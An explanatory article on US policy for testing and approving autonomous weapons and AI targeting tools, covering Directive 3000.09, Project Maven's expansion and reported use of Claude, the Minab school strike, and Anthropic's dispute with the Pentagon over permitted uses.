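The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. An example is a drone that searches an area and picks a ship to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, such as a missile that homes in on a ship chosen by the crew that launched it.

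Both kinds must go through "rigorous" hardware and software checks, then realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected and keeps to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that the earlier version had the stricter requirement that these measures "ensure" such behaviour. No finite number of tests could have literally met that standard.

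An enemy also makes test results go out of date. If a weapon hits the right target in 2,995 trials and the enemy then introduces a new decoy, those trials provide little evidence about how the weapon will respond to the decoy.

Autonomous weapons generally also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military makes them available for operations. The approval covers specific algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected countermeasures. A substantial change in any of these requires new reviews.

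Some weapons, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or ships by shooting at incoming missiles, need testing but not the senior reviews. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need", but on paper the directive's testing rules still apply. Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days and give the reason, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

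On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by September 3) and a review every year. As of early December, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

### Software that recommends targets

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any system that isn't a weapon, such as a decision-support system, which gives people information or recommendations. If an officer accepts such a system's recommendation and fires a missile, the missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. That remains true even if the officer approves nearly every recommendation without checking it.

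The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for testing AI-enabled systems under operational conditions, and the department's ethical principles call for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses. An image classifier easily fits that description, but a language model fits it only if someone limits what staff may ask it to do. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026) describes "task-based certifications" for autonomous systems. Testers could use the same approach to approve a language model for summarising reports, for example, but not for recommending targets.

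### How Maven grew

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Its uses then widened considerably:

| Date | What Maven did | How widely the military used it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Looked for 38 classes of object in drone video | First use in the Middle East, eight months after the project began |
| February 2024 | Combined images with other intelligence to help find targets | Helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in one day |
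| May 2025 | Served many commands through a shared set of tools | More than 20,000 users, over twice as many as in January |
| February 2026 | Reportedly also ran Anthropic's Claude | Helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours |

The military has disclosed little about testing at any of these stages. Jack Shanahan, the general who ran Maven, told Defense One in December 2017 that engineers needed to refine the software during its first five days in a new location. The terrain might have more scrub or fewer buildings than its training video. Maven had the same difficulty as a driverless car in a new city, but engineers finished adjusting it during real operations. People still watched the footage, which limited the harm a missed object could cause.

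*AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), a Bloomberg news report, gave the most specific accuracy figures. Soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while the Maven software was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Maven was much faster, so it could still be useful for suggesting where people should look, but its users needed to know that it was much less accurate in snow.

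These figures cover object recognition in images, not how well a language model summarises intelligence or suggests a target. No comparable results for Claude within Maven seem to be public. As late as October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's watchdog agency, described Maven only as a tool for finding and identifying things in images and video, so someone who relied on that description would not know to ask about the general model in Maven.

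### The war on Iran and the school in Minab

The US and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. People may still have had time to check them. If each check took one person an hour, 125 people working eight-hour shifts could have checked 1,000 targets, and staff may have prepared much of the list before the war.

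One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the public explanations come from press reports that cite US officials. These officials blamed outdated intelligence, a failure to heed warnings and over-reliance on AI.

Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported.

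The role of any language model in the Minab strike is unknown. Claude's reported presence in Maven doesn't show that anyone used it to choose or check this target.

The officials' three explanations would also call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, better object recognition would not have helped, because a program can locate a building correctly and still rely on an old record of what the building is used for. Palantir's statement could be true in that case, since software can work as designed on bad data. If staff ignored warnings, a check worked but nobody acted on the result. If they relied too heavily on AI, the human review was too weak to catch its mistakes. All three may have contributed.

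Amodei's answer also shows that developers can't learn from and fix faults that their customers keep classified. OpenAI can study millions of ChatGPT conversations and repair the faults it finds, but Amodei couldn't say whether Anthropic's model had contributed to one of the war's worst known errors.

### The case for speed and the case for waiting

The White House memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, while competitors deployed it with little regard for human oversight. It orders agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race. He said the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

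The memorandum still requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification", asks for standard methods within 120 days and plans a test range for national security AI. It argues that the military can test properly while moving much faster. This is plausible where paperwork causes the delay, but less so where the evidence takes time to gather, as with a weapon that has to work in winter.

Suppose a targeting tool would save five soldiers' lives a month, and a four-month test would reduce the number of civilians it is expected to kill by mistake from 20 to five. Testing first would save 15 civilians, but 20 soldiers the tool could have saved would die during the delay, so a commander who values soldiers' and civilians' lives equally would use the tool at once. If the tool would save only three soldiers a month, 12 would die during the delay, and the same commander would test first. In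 peacetime no soldiers would die because of the delay, so the urgency of war is a strong reason to finish tests before a war begins.

A commander who gives less weight to foreign civilians will test less, like a company that pays for only part of the harm it causes. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, argued for caution largely by citing harm to the US. In a letter to Hegseth on June 12, he warned that a hurried rewrite of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive could lead to friendly fire. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he added that the US could lose access to allied bases after an accident, and that an enemy might therefore manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause one. Deploying a weak system early could thus help a rival.

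Congress was also considering rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate draft is detailed, the House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and final passage of the Senate's rules is uncertain.

### Anthropic's refusal to allow every lawful use

In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Anthropic was one of the four companies. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth told the department to require its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models.

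Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough to run such weapons. On February 27, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court in March. The phase-out period helps explain how Claude could still have been part of Maven when the war began. Neither restriction would have barred Claude from a system in which a person approves each target.

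The Pentagon's position has a reasonable basis, because elected leaders and commanders answer for military decisions, and a supplier that could switch off a model during a battle would endanger the soldiers who depended on it. But Anthropic's second restriction also reflected a judgement that evidence was missing, and Anthropic knew the most about how the model was built. The June memorandum weakens this kind of check by directing agencies to make sure that no company can block the use of an AI system they depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

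Permission for any lawful use is also in tension with the principle that military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses". The two are compatible if the contract allows every lawful use and the Pentagon tests each one before it begins, but this leaves all the verification to the Pentagon. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the US did not design this technology and can't replicate it.

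### Whether the military skips verification or keeps it secret

Much of the missing information is deliberately kept secret. Unlike most federal agencies, the Pentagon doesn't have to publish a list of its AI uses, and its list of more than 200 AI activities was classified when GAO reviewed it. DefenseScoop reported in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that officials repeatedly declined to discuss whether they had approved any autonomous weapon. Notices under the law on waivers go to congressional committees, so they don't settle the question for the public either.

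There is better evidence that weapons avoid the senior reviews lawfully. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed a senior review, according to Breaking Defense. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous by policy alone, although they could operate with full autonomy. The directive exempts weapons based on how the military intends them to function. As with medical devices, the declared use determines how much evidence officials must see, and a wartime policy change could make the untested fully autonomous mode available at once.

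For its October report, GAO surveyed officials from 10 projects that use AI for tasks such as recognising targets and processing surveillance. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which suggests that those teams were checking for them. But four said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that promotes those principles had filled three of its 10 posts.

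Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 is a small share of the 378 AI uses the Pentagon reported in February. The survey is good evidence of weak oversight, especially after deployment, but it doesn't show that the military deployed any particular system untested. For Maven's language model, the public record doesn't show whether tests never took place or remain classified. Even if the tests were thorough, secrecy keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in them.

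### The UN begins to write rules

On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The governments left open whether the text will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

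Shared rules would ease the pressure only if each government believed the others were complying. Compliance is hard to show when test results are classified and a software update can turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one. The rules may also not cover systems like Maven unless the drafters include software that recommends targets.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth announced it in September as an answer to a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). An internal memo sets a target for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). That is more than a year before the UN experts' text is due.
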